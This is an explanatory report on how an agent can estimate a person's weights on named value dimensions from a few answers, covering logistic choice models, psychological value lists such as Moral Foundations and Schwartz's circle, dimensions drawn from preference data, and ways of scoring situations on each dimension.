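# Inferring a Person's Values from a Few Answers along Named Value Dimensions

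## What is learned, and from what answers

Learning a person's values from a few answers is a problem in decision analysis and artificial intelligence. An agent, usually software, has to act or advise on someone's behalf. It starts with a short list of value dimensions, which are named ways one option can be better or worse than another, such as fairness, loyalty or care. It estimates how much each dimension matters to the person from their answers to some questions or from choices they have already made. It then uses the estimate to predict what the person would endorse in cases they haven't been asked about.

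A small example will serve throughout. The agent asks a person whether to report a friend who cheated. Relative to staying silent, reporting scores +1 on fairness and −1 on loyalty. The person answering is one of three candidates, who differ in how much they care about each dimension:

| Candidate | Weight on fairness | Weight on loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first | 2 | 0.5 |
| Loyalty-first | 0.5 | 2 |
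| Even | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Each candidate's weights add up to 2.5, so the three differ only in how they divide that total among the value dimensions. Using only three candidates keeps the arithmetic short enough to do by hand, though real people do not fall into three types.

### The personal value function

A score is a number for how well an option does on one value dimension. A weight is a number for how much one person cares about that dimension. The personal value function multiplies each score by the matching weight and adds up the results:

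u(option) = w₁ × s₁(option) + w₂ × s₂(option) + … 

The option with the highest total comes first in that person's ranking.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two routes for a car trip. Efficiency is travel time and sustainability is fuel use, both counted as negative numbers. The short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a traveller who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4. The highway comes out slightly better, although it is slower and this traveller puts speed first, because in a weighted sum a large gain on a lesser value can make up for a small loss on a greater one. A strict ranking of values, where the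 top value always decides, would have picked the city route.

The same case shows that a weight depends on the scales used, so one dimension can be called "twice as important" as another only relative to those scales. If travel time is recorded in units half as long, every efficiency score doubles, and the weight on efficiency must be halved to keep the ranking the same. Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010) call the weighted sum the simplest and most important function of its kind, but allow it only when certain independence conditions hold between the dimensions. Roughly, how much loyalty a person would give up for a given gain in fairness must not depend on how the options score on care. People's values may not meet these conditions, and that possibility matters more for moral values than for travel time.

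### What a value means and how much it matters

Scores and weights are separate unknowns. The scores come from the grounding, the rule or model that turns a described situation into numbers and so fixes what "fairness" means in practice, while the weights belong to the person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore first learn the grounding from examples of which option does better on a single value, and then learn each person's weights from that person's own choices.

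They assume that everyone in a given setting shares roughly one grounding and that only the weights differ from person to person. They grant that this can fail, because fairness may mean balanced give and take to some people and an equal division of the workload to others. They make the assumption because two people's weights are easier to compare when they multiply the same scores. Their tests used simulated firefighters and drivers, so the results are not evidence that real people share a grounding. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite premise, that background and experience shape how each individual interprets a value concept. They tested whether a language model can predict a person's interpretations from examples of how that person labels the sentiment, emotion, argument and topics in a text.

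Two people may refuse to report the friend who cheated for different reasons. One may care little about fairness, while the other may care about it a great deal but think the penalty for cheating is itself unfair. If the agent holds the fairness score of reporting at +1, both refusals lower its estimate of the fairness weight, which is a mistake for the second person. A personal grounding would correct this but add many more unknowns, which a handful of answers can seldom determine. Most methods that work with few answers therefore fix the grounding and learn only the weights.

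### From weights to answers

People do not answer with perfect consistency, least of all when two options are close. The logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, allows for this. Let x be the list of differences between two options, A's score minus B's score on each dimension, and let w be the list of weights. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

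where w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching difference. That sum equals u(A) − u(B), so the chance of choosing A depends only on A's advantage in value. No advantage gives a chance of 50%. An advantage of 1 gives 73%, of 2 gives 88% and of 3 gives 95%, and a disadvantage gives the mirror image. For the friend who cheated, with A as reporting and B as silence, x is (+1, −1). A dimension on which the two options tie drops out of the sum altogether, and the answer then carries no information about its weight.

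*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) gives the usual reason for choosing this S-shaped curve, which is that it allows for occasional errors by the person answering. The formula is now close to a default. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) attributes it to most earlier work on learning from pairwise preferences, and uses it to fit a separate reward model for each user. A reward model is a trained model that scores an AI system's output or behaviour by how much people are expected to prefer it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) likewise treats logistic fitting of score differences as what a standard learner does, before examining the case in which a person's limited attention distorts the answers. The formula's wide use is little evidence that it describes people accurately, and this last paper treats it as an assumption the learner makes.

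The curve also makes the size of the weights matter for predicting answers, whereas only their ratio matters for ranking options. Weights of (2, 1) and (20, 10) put the two car routes in the same order. But with (2, 1), the highway's advantage is 0.2 and the formula gives the traveller a 55% chance of choosing it, while with (20, 10), the advantage is 2 and the chance is 88%. Larger weights therefore describe someone who answers more consistently. Some versions of the formula represent this consistency with a separate number, the temperature, which divides the advantage before the curve is applied. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) identifies the plain version as the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of one.

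A learner can predict a person's answers well and still get the weights wrong. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that when the learner does not choose which pairs the person sees, it can efficiently learn to predict answers to new comparisons, provided that any noise in the answers is well behaved. Without strong assumptions, however, it cannot recover the weights for a large set of data distributions, even when the person never errs. Prediction may be enough for an agent that only meets cases like those it asked about, but the weights matter if the cases change or somebody wants to read them.

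### Kinds of answer, and how many

The formula takes pairwise comparisons directly: the person sees two options and says which is better. Other kinds of answer need some translation.

A label of approval or disapproval concerns one option. The agent can treat it as a comparison with the obvious alternative, so that approving of the report counts as preferring it to silence. Where no alternative is obvious, the agent compares the option's value with the threshold above which this person approves, which it must also estimate. A rating, such as 7 out of 10, carries more information than a yes or a no, but two people who value an option equally may rate it differently, so the agent has to learn how each person uses the scale as well as their weights.

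Someone who explains a choice by saying "I'd report him, it isn't fair on the others" has named the dimension that decided it, which the agent would have to guess from the choice alone. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), descriptive feedback concerns features of an option, whereas the other kinds mostly concern an option as a whole. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue for using both choices and explanations, because values often stay implicit in what people do and come out in how they justify it. They cite earlier work by Siebert and colleagues, who estimated people's priorities from their survey choices and stated motivations, and gave precedence to the motivations. Liscio and colleagues are wary of questionnaires that ask people directly how much they value fairness, because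 in their view the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and do not match real behaviour.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), following a scheme by Jeon and colleagues, treats all these kinds of feedback as choices from a set. The set is two options in a comparison, a range of numbers in a rating, and every available course of action in a demonstration, where the person shows what to do. An agent can then learn from a mix of these kinds as long as it knows, for each answer, what else the person could have answered.

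There is no agreed number for "few", but a reasonable working range is five to fifty answers, about what a person will put up with in one or two sittings. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a study by Yntema and Klem of how safe it is to land a plane under different conditions of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Twenty US Air Force pilots each saw forty pairs of situations and chose one from each pair. The researchers used these choices only to check a function they had already built from other questions. Fifty answers is thus a generous upper limit for a patient professional, and most users of an app will give far fewer. Each choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so twenty choices carry at most twenty bits, and less if the agent could have guessed some of the answers.

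### Why the dimensions have names

The dimensions in a weighted sum do not have to be named. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* uses the same linear formula with features from a language model whose last layer has been removed. The remaining layers turn any text into a list of numbers, commonly thousands of them, and each number has its own weight. These numbers can capture distinctions that nobody has a word for, which is an advantage when there is enough data.

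With only twenty answers, a model with thousands of weights is mostly a burden. Twenty answers are enough to estimate the weights of five named dimensions usefully, but they can't determine thousands of weights unless the agent gets nearly all of its knowledge from elsewhere. Named dimensions also let the person correct the agent. Someone who reads that the agent thinks they care four times as much about fairness as about loyalty can change that figure directly, without answering another thirty questions. They couldn't do this with the weight on an unnamed entry in a language model's internal list. However, the agent can't represent a concern that isn't among the named dimensions. A person who corrects the weight on "fairness" is also relying on their own idea of fairness, which may differ from what the agent's fairness scores are based on.

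### Where the idea comes from

People used weighted sums to make decisions before they tried to teach them to machines. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) describes a method for people facing a hard decision of their own, such as choosing between cars that differ in cost, comfort, prestige and performance. The decision maker rates each car on each attribute, gives each attribute a weight, and combines the results by a rule, the simplest being addition. The argument for the method was that people who judge complicated options as a whole tend to be inconsistent or fall back on simplistic strategies. *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) covers the theory at book length.

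Keeney already wanted a formula that needed as few questions as possible, and he thought that putting the decision maker's preferences into numbers was the weakest link in decision analysis. For three attributes, the additive form needs only three constants, plus a curve for each attribute showing how good each level of it is. The more flexible formula in the pilots' study, which let the attributes interact, needed eight constants. But in this tradition an analyst sat with the decision maker and asked about trade-offs one at a time, and the decision maker knew what the questions were for.

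The idea of a machine that works out the function from evidence came with what is now called value learning. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) considered hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. He proposed agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, given some account of what counts as evidence about it. In a passage quoted on the discussion site LessWrong, he describes an agent with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. The three candidates above are such a pool, and Bayesian updating is the rule for revising their probabilities. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compared the task with recognising cats in video, where nobody can write down the rule but a system can learn it from labelled examples. He described an open problem, which is that the examples may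 leave out something relevant. He argued that a safe learner would have to notice plausibly relevant dimensions on which it had no data and ask its operators about them.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) says that no proposal had a satisfactory definition of human values, and argues that preference, in the economist's sense of whatever a person picks, is not an adequate one. In one experiment it cites, children get the treats on the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats anyway, and end up with two. A learner that went by outcomes alone would conclude that these children prefer fewer treats. Sotala suggests instead that values are mental concepts that have taken on positive or negative feeling through past reward. Whether or not that theory is right, the experiment matters for an agent that has only twenty answers, any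 of which may be a slip of this kind. The methods described here try to learn something narrower than either definition, namely what the person would endorse, as far as weights on a given list can express it.

Liscio and colleagues divide what they call value inference into three steps. Identification means finding the values relevant to a context, whether from general lists such as moral foundations theory and Schwartz's basic values or from the people concerned. Estimation means working out how each person ranks those values. Aggregation means combining many people's priorities into one set for a society. This report covers one person's values, so it leaves out aggregation.

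The division helps to locate errors. The paper gives the example of a public consultation on COVID-19 rules in which the priorities estimated for one participant, Amber, are far from everyone else's. She may be unusual, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or the list of values may lack something she cares about. Further questions can correct a misreading. But if the list is incomplete, more comparisons on the same dimensions will only make the agent more confident in a wrong estimate, and it has to go back to choosing the values.

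## Choosing the value dimensions

Designers can take a list of value dimensions from psychological theory, draw one up with the people whose decisions are at stake, or extract one from records of people's past preferences. The theories come with questionnaires that researchers have tested on thousands of people in many countries. The people concerned know what matters in their own situation, and preference data can reveal considerations that nobody thought to list.

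### Moral Foundations Theory

Moral Foundations Theory dates from 2004, when the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for moral concerns that recur across societies. They proposed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). The founders have never insisted on a fixed number, and Jesse Graham and others later set conditions for adding to the list. People must commonly use the concern when they judge others, react quickly and emotionally when someone violates it, and show it in many cultures. There must also be evidence that people are born prepared for it, and an evolutionary explanation of why they would be.

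The original questionnaire has 30 items. For half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a moral statement.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is a concern for equal treatment and outcomes, while proportionality is a concern that people be rewarded according to their merit or contribution. Over four rounds of testing, the researchers cut 116 candidate statements to 36, six for each of six moral foundations. People rate each statement from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". In the last round, with 3,902 people in 19 countries, the average correlation between equality and proportionality was only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United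 Arab Emirates. Knowing how much a person cares about equality therefore helps little in predicting how much they care about proportionality.

Splitting fairness into proportionality and equality affects what an agent can infer from answers about the friend who cheated. Cheating gets someone a reward they have not earned, so reporting the friend scores +1 on proportionality and roughly 0 on equality. Suppose two people both give proportionality a weight of 2 and loyalty a weight of 0.5, but the first gives equality a weight of 0 and the second gives it a weight of 2. They are equally likely to report the friend. The agent then asks whether a team should share a prize equally although one member did most of the work. Equal sharing scores +1 on equality and −1 on proportionality, so its advantage is −2 for the first person and 0 for the second. The logistic choice model gives them a 12% and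 a 50% chance of choosing it. If both had given the same answers about the friend, an agent with a single fairness dimension would make the same prediction for both.

Loyalty raises a different problem, because none of the six loyalty statements in the newer questionnaire is about friends. Three are about one's country, two about one's community and one about a sports team. Someone indifferent to patriotism may still refuse to report a friend, and a low loyalty score from this questionnaire would mislead the agent about them.

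### How well the foundations hold up

Psychologists check a list of value dimensions with factor analysis, which tests whether answers cluster as the theory predicts, so that a person who agrees with one loyalty statement tends to agree with the others. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which shows how much better the proposed clusters reproduce the correlations between answers than a model in which the answers are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1, and the usual threshold for a good fit is 0.95.

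Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, point out that the original international sample of 34,476 people gave a CFI of only 0.824 for the five foundations. Five clusters did fit better than fewer, and another common index was adequate. Zakharin and Bates then built a different model from five studies of their own, with 11,496 people in total. Zakharin and Bates (2024), in their *Correction*, list results from other places, including these for the 30-item questionnaire with five foundations:

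| Sample | People | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe, online | 413 | 0.876 |
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | 0.850 |
| Latin America, online | 411 | 0.841 |
| South Asia, online | 299 | 0.838 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | 0.829 |
| United States, online | 26,014 | 0.824 |
| Western Europe, online | 1,670 | 0.811 |

The CFI is lowest in Western Europe, so the poor fit is not just a result of using a Western list in other cultures. The online samples are weak evidence about other cultures because their participants found an academic website and answered in English. The CFI also tends to be low when items correlate only weakly with one another, so some researchers discount it here.

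Tests of the five moral foundations across countries have produced conflicting results. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for five foundations in 30 societies using a shorter version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, although the items related to the foundations differently in Western and non-Western cultures. Atari and colleagues object that this study sorted societies into just two groups. A Dutch study, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, could not establish that the 20-item version measures the same thing in men and women. It also reports an earlier test in 27 countries, where the five-factor model failed in most countries because the foundations overlapped too much.

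The newer questionnaire does better. Atari and colleagues report a CFI of 0.979 when any statement may relate to any foundation, and 0.896 in a stricter test that allowed for differences between countries. The higher figure is somewhat too favorable, because it comes from the same answers the researchers had used to drop 14 of the last 50 statements. They also advise caution in comparing purity scores between countries, because people with the same level of concern answered some purity statements differently depending on where they lived. One proportionality statement, "I feel good when I see cheaters get caught and punished," is close to the case of the friend. Its link to proportionality was weak, at 0.29 compared with about 0.7 for most care statements, and it had a link of 0.20 to loyalty, so even in this data disapproval of cheats does not belong clearly to one foundation.

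Few independent studies have tested this version so far. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* found that it works the same way for male and female trainee teachers in Ghana, with CFI values of 0.959 to 0.967. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, have published a plan to test it on about 1,200 people in Germany.

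The foundations are therefore usable as a checklist of topics, but it is less certain that they are separate quantities or that they mean the same thing everywhere. Differences in meaning matter most when an agent uses other people's answers to interpret this person's.

An agent also can't simply use questionnaire scores as its weights. Sagar's *Patronus* describes a game-playing agent with a weight for each of the five foundations. The weights for its liberal, moderate and conservative versions are the average questionnaire scores of those groups in the United States, rescaled to add up to 1. But a score records how strongly people endorse a concern on its own, whereas a weight has to express how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Two people with identical scores may make that trade differently.

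### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz's theory covers what people want from life, not just morality. In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), he started from three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, coordination between individuals, and the survival of groups. From these he derived ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security.

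Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle. Neighbours on the circle share a motivation, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, conformity lies next to tradition and across from self-direction, because obeying and preserving custom go together and both restrict choosing for oneself. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values, separating, for instance, self-direction in thought from self-direction in action.

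In the original survey, people rate values such as equality or pleasure as guiding principles in their lives. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes the scale as running from −1 for a value the person opposes, through 0 for one that is unimportant, to 7 for one of supreme importance. Most people rate most values as fairly important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating to see which values that person rates above or below it. In the current questionnaire for the 19 values, respondents read 57 short portraits of a person and say how much each one resembles them.

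The evidence across countries is stronger for Schwartz's values than for the moral foundations. Schwartz and colleagues first tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) found the predicted order around the circle when they pooled answers from all 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the great majority of groups.

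The circle lets an agent infer more from an answer, because one that shows a strong concern for tradition is also mild evidence of a concern for conformity and against a concern for self-direction. The circle helps less in the case of the friend who cheated. Standing by a friend belongs to benevolence, which covers the welfare of people close to us, and fairness to the other students belongs to universalism, which extends the concern to everyone. Because these two values are neighbours on the circle, the theory predicts that a person who cares about one will tend to care about the other, but it doesn't predict which one the person will put first when they conflict.

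### Morality-as-Cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry derived his list of moral domains from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. In his theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. There are several such problems in game theory, so there should be a moral domain for each. He lists seven: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

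Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments of these seven kinds of behaviour and found 962, all but one of them favourable. This is good evidence that approval of the seven is widespread, but no evidence that individuals differ along seven separate dimensions. An agent needs such evidence before it gives each dimension a weight.

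The questionnaire gives more direct evidence on that. As in the older moral foundations questionnaire, people rate how relevant considerations are and how much they agree with statements. *Mapping Morality with a Compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) reports four studies in which the seven-part model fitted the answers and the five-part moral foundations model did not. However, the developers of the seven-part questionnaire ran this comparison themselves, and there is much less questionnaire evidence from many countries for their model than for Schwartz's values.

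In the case of the friend who cheated, the theory usefully separates loyalty to a group from what a person owes someone who has helped them. But it has no separate dimension for compassion towards strangers, which is a serious gap for an agent that advises on charity or medical care.

### Is there only harm?

Kurt Gray and colleagues reject the idea of several foundations. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Schein and Gray argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they see someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. On this view, disloyalty and impurity seem wrong because people perceive harm in them. The evidence includes experiments in which people saw victims in seemingly victimless offences, even when they had to answer quickly. In *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), Gray and Keeney add that the purity offences in earlier studies were stranger and milder than the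 harm offences, so a difference in how people judged them might have nothing to do with purity.

Defenders of several moral foundations reply that the theory defines "harm" too broadly. If damage to a person's soul or to the social order counts, then almost any wrong is a harm, and the distinctions between foundations become distinctions between kinds of harm. They can also cite evidence that people judge harm and impurity differently. *When Ignorance Is No Excuse* (Young and Saxe, 2011) found that a lack of intent excuses a harmful act, such as poisoning somebody by accident, much more than it excuses an impure one, such as unknowingly sleeping with a sibling.

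If Gray is right, people differ mainly in where they see harm, so their differences lie mostly in the scores rather than the weights. One person sees harm to the honest student who lost a place to a cheat, and another sees harm to the friend who faces expulsion. An agent could represent both people with a single harm dimension, but it would need a separate grounding of that dimension for each person. Separate fairness and loyalty dimensions record the same difference more simply, and an agent can use them without deciding whether both reduce to harm.

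### Lists from the people concerned

General values can be too broad to help with a particular decision. For uHelp, an app for finding help within one's social network, Osman and d'Inverno drew the values from meetings with users instead of using Schwartz's list. Both meanings of fairness mentioned earlier came up there. Single mothers wanted balanced give and take, while a community supporting older people wanted the workload divided evenly, because older people mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. Institutions can also supply the list. When the same researchers worked with doctors and firefighters, they used values already defined by the organisations concerned.

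Meetings are impractical with thousands of people. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, offer a method called Axies, which draws a list of values from written opinions. They used opinions from two public consultations in the Netherlands in 2020, in which residents chose between policies and could explain why. One was on lifting COVID-19 restrictions (59,461 opinions) and the other was on local energy policy (3,221).

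The method has two stages. In the first, each annotator works alone and reads one opinion at a time. After reading the opinion that loneliness kills more people than the virus, for example, an annotator might add "mental health" to a list of values, with keywords such as "stress". A language model turns every opinion into numbers, which the software uses to choose the next one. It picks the opinion least like those the group has already read and the values this annotator has already listed, so a few dozen opinions can cover much of the range. The annotator stops when new opinions no longer change the list.

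In the second stage, three annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values, and they decide whether to merge, reword or keep them, then move on to the next pair. At the end, they write a sentence for each value saying what someone who holds it wants. Each list took about nine person-hours in total.

Two groups of three worked separately on both topics. One COVID-19 list included well-being, safety, economic prosperity, enjoyment and autonomy. The energy lists had values such as landscape preservation and energy independence, which no general theory would have supplied. The two groups never produced the same list, but every value in one list overlapped with at least one in the other. On energy policy, for instance, one group listed fairness, which the other divided into equal opportunities and regional benefits.

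Liscio and colleagues compared these lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with a background in policy judged that the context-specific values would be far more useful for a decision in the context they were made for. Then 72 people recruited online rated how clear the values were and used them to label opinions. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the COVID-19 ones. But they applied the context-specific values more often and agreed more about where those values applied, while their agreement was poor for most of Schwartz's values.

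This is an advantage because an agent cannot learn a weight for a value that people do not recognise in actual cases. But the test was small, with six annotators who were all researchers or graduate students. A list from a public consultation also describes a population, so someone whose main concern is rare in that population may not find it on the list.

### Dimensions from preference data

AI developers collect large sets of comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers from a language model. These sets were mostly meant for training models, but they also contain evidence of what those people value. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract named dimensions from them in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, without deciding in advance what to look for.

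The researchers use a standard language tool to turn each of the two answers into a long list of numbers called an embedding, then subtract one embedding from the other to capture how the answers differ. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs has 32 features, with an average of four active for each pair of answers. Larger numbers made the features more redundant and harder to interpret, and barely improved prediction.

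To name each feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs of answers in which the feature is strongly active and ask it to describe the difference. A second language model then uses the description to judge which answer in each of up to 300 new pairs has more of the described quality. The researchers drop the feature if these judgments do not correlate significantly with it. They look at what people chose only after this check. They fit a logistic regression, which has the same S-shaped curve as the logistic choice model, to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen, holding answer length constant.

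Across seven datasets, a few readable features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A reward model trained directly on the text, without named features, scored 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of what the full embeddings could achieve. Where people had explained their choices in writing, the explanations also gave the feature names some support. A language model matched the explanation to one of the active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

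Many of the features concern style. In one dataset, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In another, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Knowing that a person likes bullet points helps an agent write for them, but it doesn't help the agent predict whether they would report a friend. These style features appeared even though the researchers had tried to keep to subjective matters by leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

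Even features that sound like values can mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the people choosing placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that people disliked answers that raised sustainability where it was irrelevant. An agent that treated the 34-point drop as a measure of how much these people cared about the environment would have badly misjudged them.

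A person's choice carries no information about value dimensions on which the options score equally, so much of what a dataset can show depends on how it was made. In the PRISM dataset, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in tone and in whether the model would answer at all. Community Alignment used a single model to write four answers expressing diverse values, and these differed much more in content.

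*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo et al., 2025) describes a mathematically simpler method called Decomposed Reward Models. For each comparison, the method subtracts the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction acts as a small reward model. An agent can fit a new person's weights on these directions from a few comparisons, without training a network. Some directions correspond roughly to helpfulness, safety or humour.

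The two methods differ most in how easy their results are to read. Every comparison has some score on every principal component, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes it with about four features, which is closer to how a person would explain a choice. Principal components must also lie at right angles, although people's concerns can overlap, as care and fairness often do. The components are ordered by how much the texts vary along them, which may have little to do with what people care about, and the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. The two papers measured success differently, so their results do not show which method predicts better. Sparse features are the better starting point for an agent that has to show a person their own weights.

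### Testing a list

Before asking anyone a question, a designer can check a proposed list in five ways.

The dimensions should first cover the reasons behind people's decisions in the setting. To check this, the designer can collect a few dozen real decisions, with the reasons people gave, and count how many of the reasons fit a dimension on the list. If the only match for "he's my friend" is a dimension about one's country, the list needs another dimension. Some gaps will only show up later, as errors in prediction.

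Two dimensions overlap too much if their scores rise and fall together in nearly every case the agent will meet. Values that people find hard to tell apart may overlap in this way. When Liscio and colleagues asked how easily people could tell pairs of values apart, on a scale from 1 to 5, conformity and tradition scored 1.67, while conformity and self-direction scored 5. Values that are hard to tell apart may still need separate weights, as equality and proportionality do, if the agent will face cases where they conflict.

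The designer should also ask whether people differ along the dimension. If everyone gives it about the same weight, it still belongs in the personal value function, but the agent can fix the weight in advance and ask about other dimensions. People differ on some of the moral foundations. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, conservatives rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than people on the left do, while both sides value proportionality. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports further differences by gender and religion, along with the researchers' caution that everyone in their samples was educated enough to complete an online survey. Movva and colleagues measured differences between individuals directly and found that the preference for paragraphs over lists varied about twice as much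 from person to person as any other feature. Even for this feature, learning the preference separately for each person improved prediction by only 1.1 percentage points at most after 16 conversations.

A designer can easily forget to check whether the person understands the names of the values. One of the energy lists contained a value called "distrust", by which the annotators meant that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf. It was the only value from Axies whose average clarity rating fell below the middle of the scale. A simple check is to show someone the name, ask which of two options does better on that value, and compare their choice with the agent's scores.

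The last check is how many answers the dimensions require. Suppose the agent only needs to classify each weight as low, medium or high, with all three equally likely beforehand and the weights independent of one another. Each dimension then requires log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and each choice provides at most one bit.

| List | Dimensions | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations, newer version | 6 | 9.5 |
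| Morality-as-Cooperation | 7 | 11.1 |
| Schwartz, original | 10 | 15.8 |
| Axies, longer energy list | 14 | 22.2 |
| Schwartz, refined | 19 | 30.1 |
| *What's in My Human Feedback?* | 32 | 50.7 |

With twenty perfect answers, the agent could therefore estimate at most twelve weights, even at this rough precision. Real answers carry less information, so five to eight dimensions is more sensible unless the agent already knows much about the person. An agent that advises students would do better with proportionality, equality, care, loyalty to friends and respect for the school's rules than with all 19 of Schwartz's values, most of which would rarely decide a case.

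## Scoring a situation on each dimension

Before an agent can learn from an answer about the friend who cheated, it must turn the question into score differences, here +1 on fairness and −1 on loyalty for reporting. Every later calculation uses only these numbers, not the wording of the question. If the agent wrongly scores reporting as −1 on fairness, it will treat each decision to report as evidence that the person cares little about fairness, and more answers about similar cases will make it more confident in that mistake.

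Designers can get scores in four ways. They can ask people to rate the options, have a classifier or language model label them, train a scoring function on comparisons about a single value, or work out the score of a new case from similar cases.

### Ratings by people

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked people to rate 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". The ratings ran from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. On fairness, 0 meant a very unfair action and 100 a very fair one. Twenty people rated the actions for each quality, and the researchers averaged their ratings to get each action's score.

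Averaging removes much of the random error. If one person's ratings typically differ from the general opinion by 20 points, the average of twenty people's ratings differs from it by about 4.5 (20 divided by the square root of 20). But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, and these raters were all English-speaking internet users from the United States.

The method also needs many raters, 200 for fifty actions. An agent that meets new situations every day can't recruit twenty people for each one, so human ratings are mostly useful for training or checking an automatic scorer. The agent could instead ask its own user to rate the options, which would capture that person's idea of fairness, but each rating would use up one of the few answers the user is willing to give.

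### Labels from classifiers and language models

Software can label far more text than people can, but it is not yet very accurate at recognising specific values. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained classifiers to find Schwartz's 19 values in 74,000 English sentences from news articles and political manifestos. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels found. A perfect classifier scores 1. Their best system, which combined several models, averaged 0.332 over the 19 values, weighting rare and common values equally.

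A standard classifier scored 0.282 when it assigned only values with a predicted probability above 50%. Tuning this threshold raised the score to 0.315, because the usual threshold misses many rare values. When a scorer misses a value in both options, the agent wrongly records a tie.

The classifiers did better at detecting whether a sentence expresses any value, with an F1 of about 0.73. However, roughly half of the sentences expressed one, so labeling every sentence as expressing a value would have given an F1 of about 0.67.

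The sentences often only hint at a value, and giving the classifier some of the surrounding text made no reliable difference. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, such as benevolence and universalism, are also hard to tell apart, and these two conflict when a friend has cheated. Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse than the best system, but they are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

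A label that only marks a value as present is also not a score, because it leaves out the direction. A sentence about standing by a friend and a sentence about betraying one would both be labeled with loyalty. The annotators had marked whether each value was attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged the two, as earlier work had done. An agent using such a classifier would still have to work out which option serves loyalty and which harms it. It may do better to ask a language model directly which option is more loyal, and by how much.

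People disagree about value labels too. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two of twelve annotators read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and picked its main value from Schwartz's original ten values. The two picked the same value 62.4% of the time. Annotators agreed more often, 78.1% of the time, with a label that two language models had jointly chosen.

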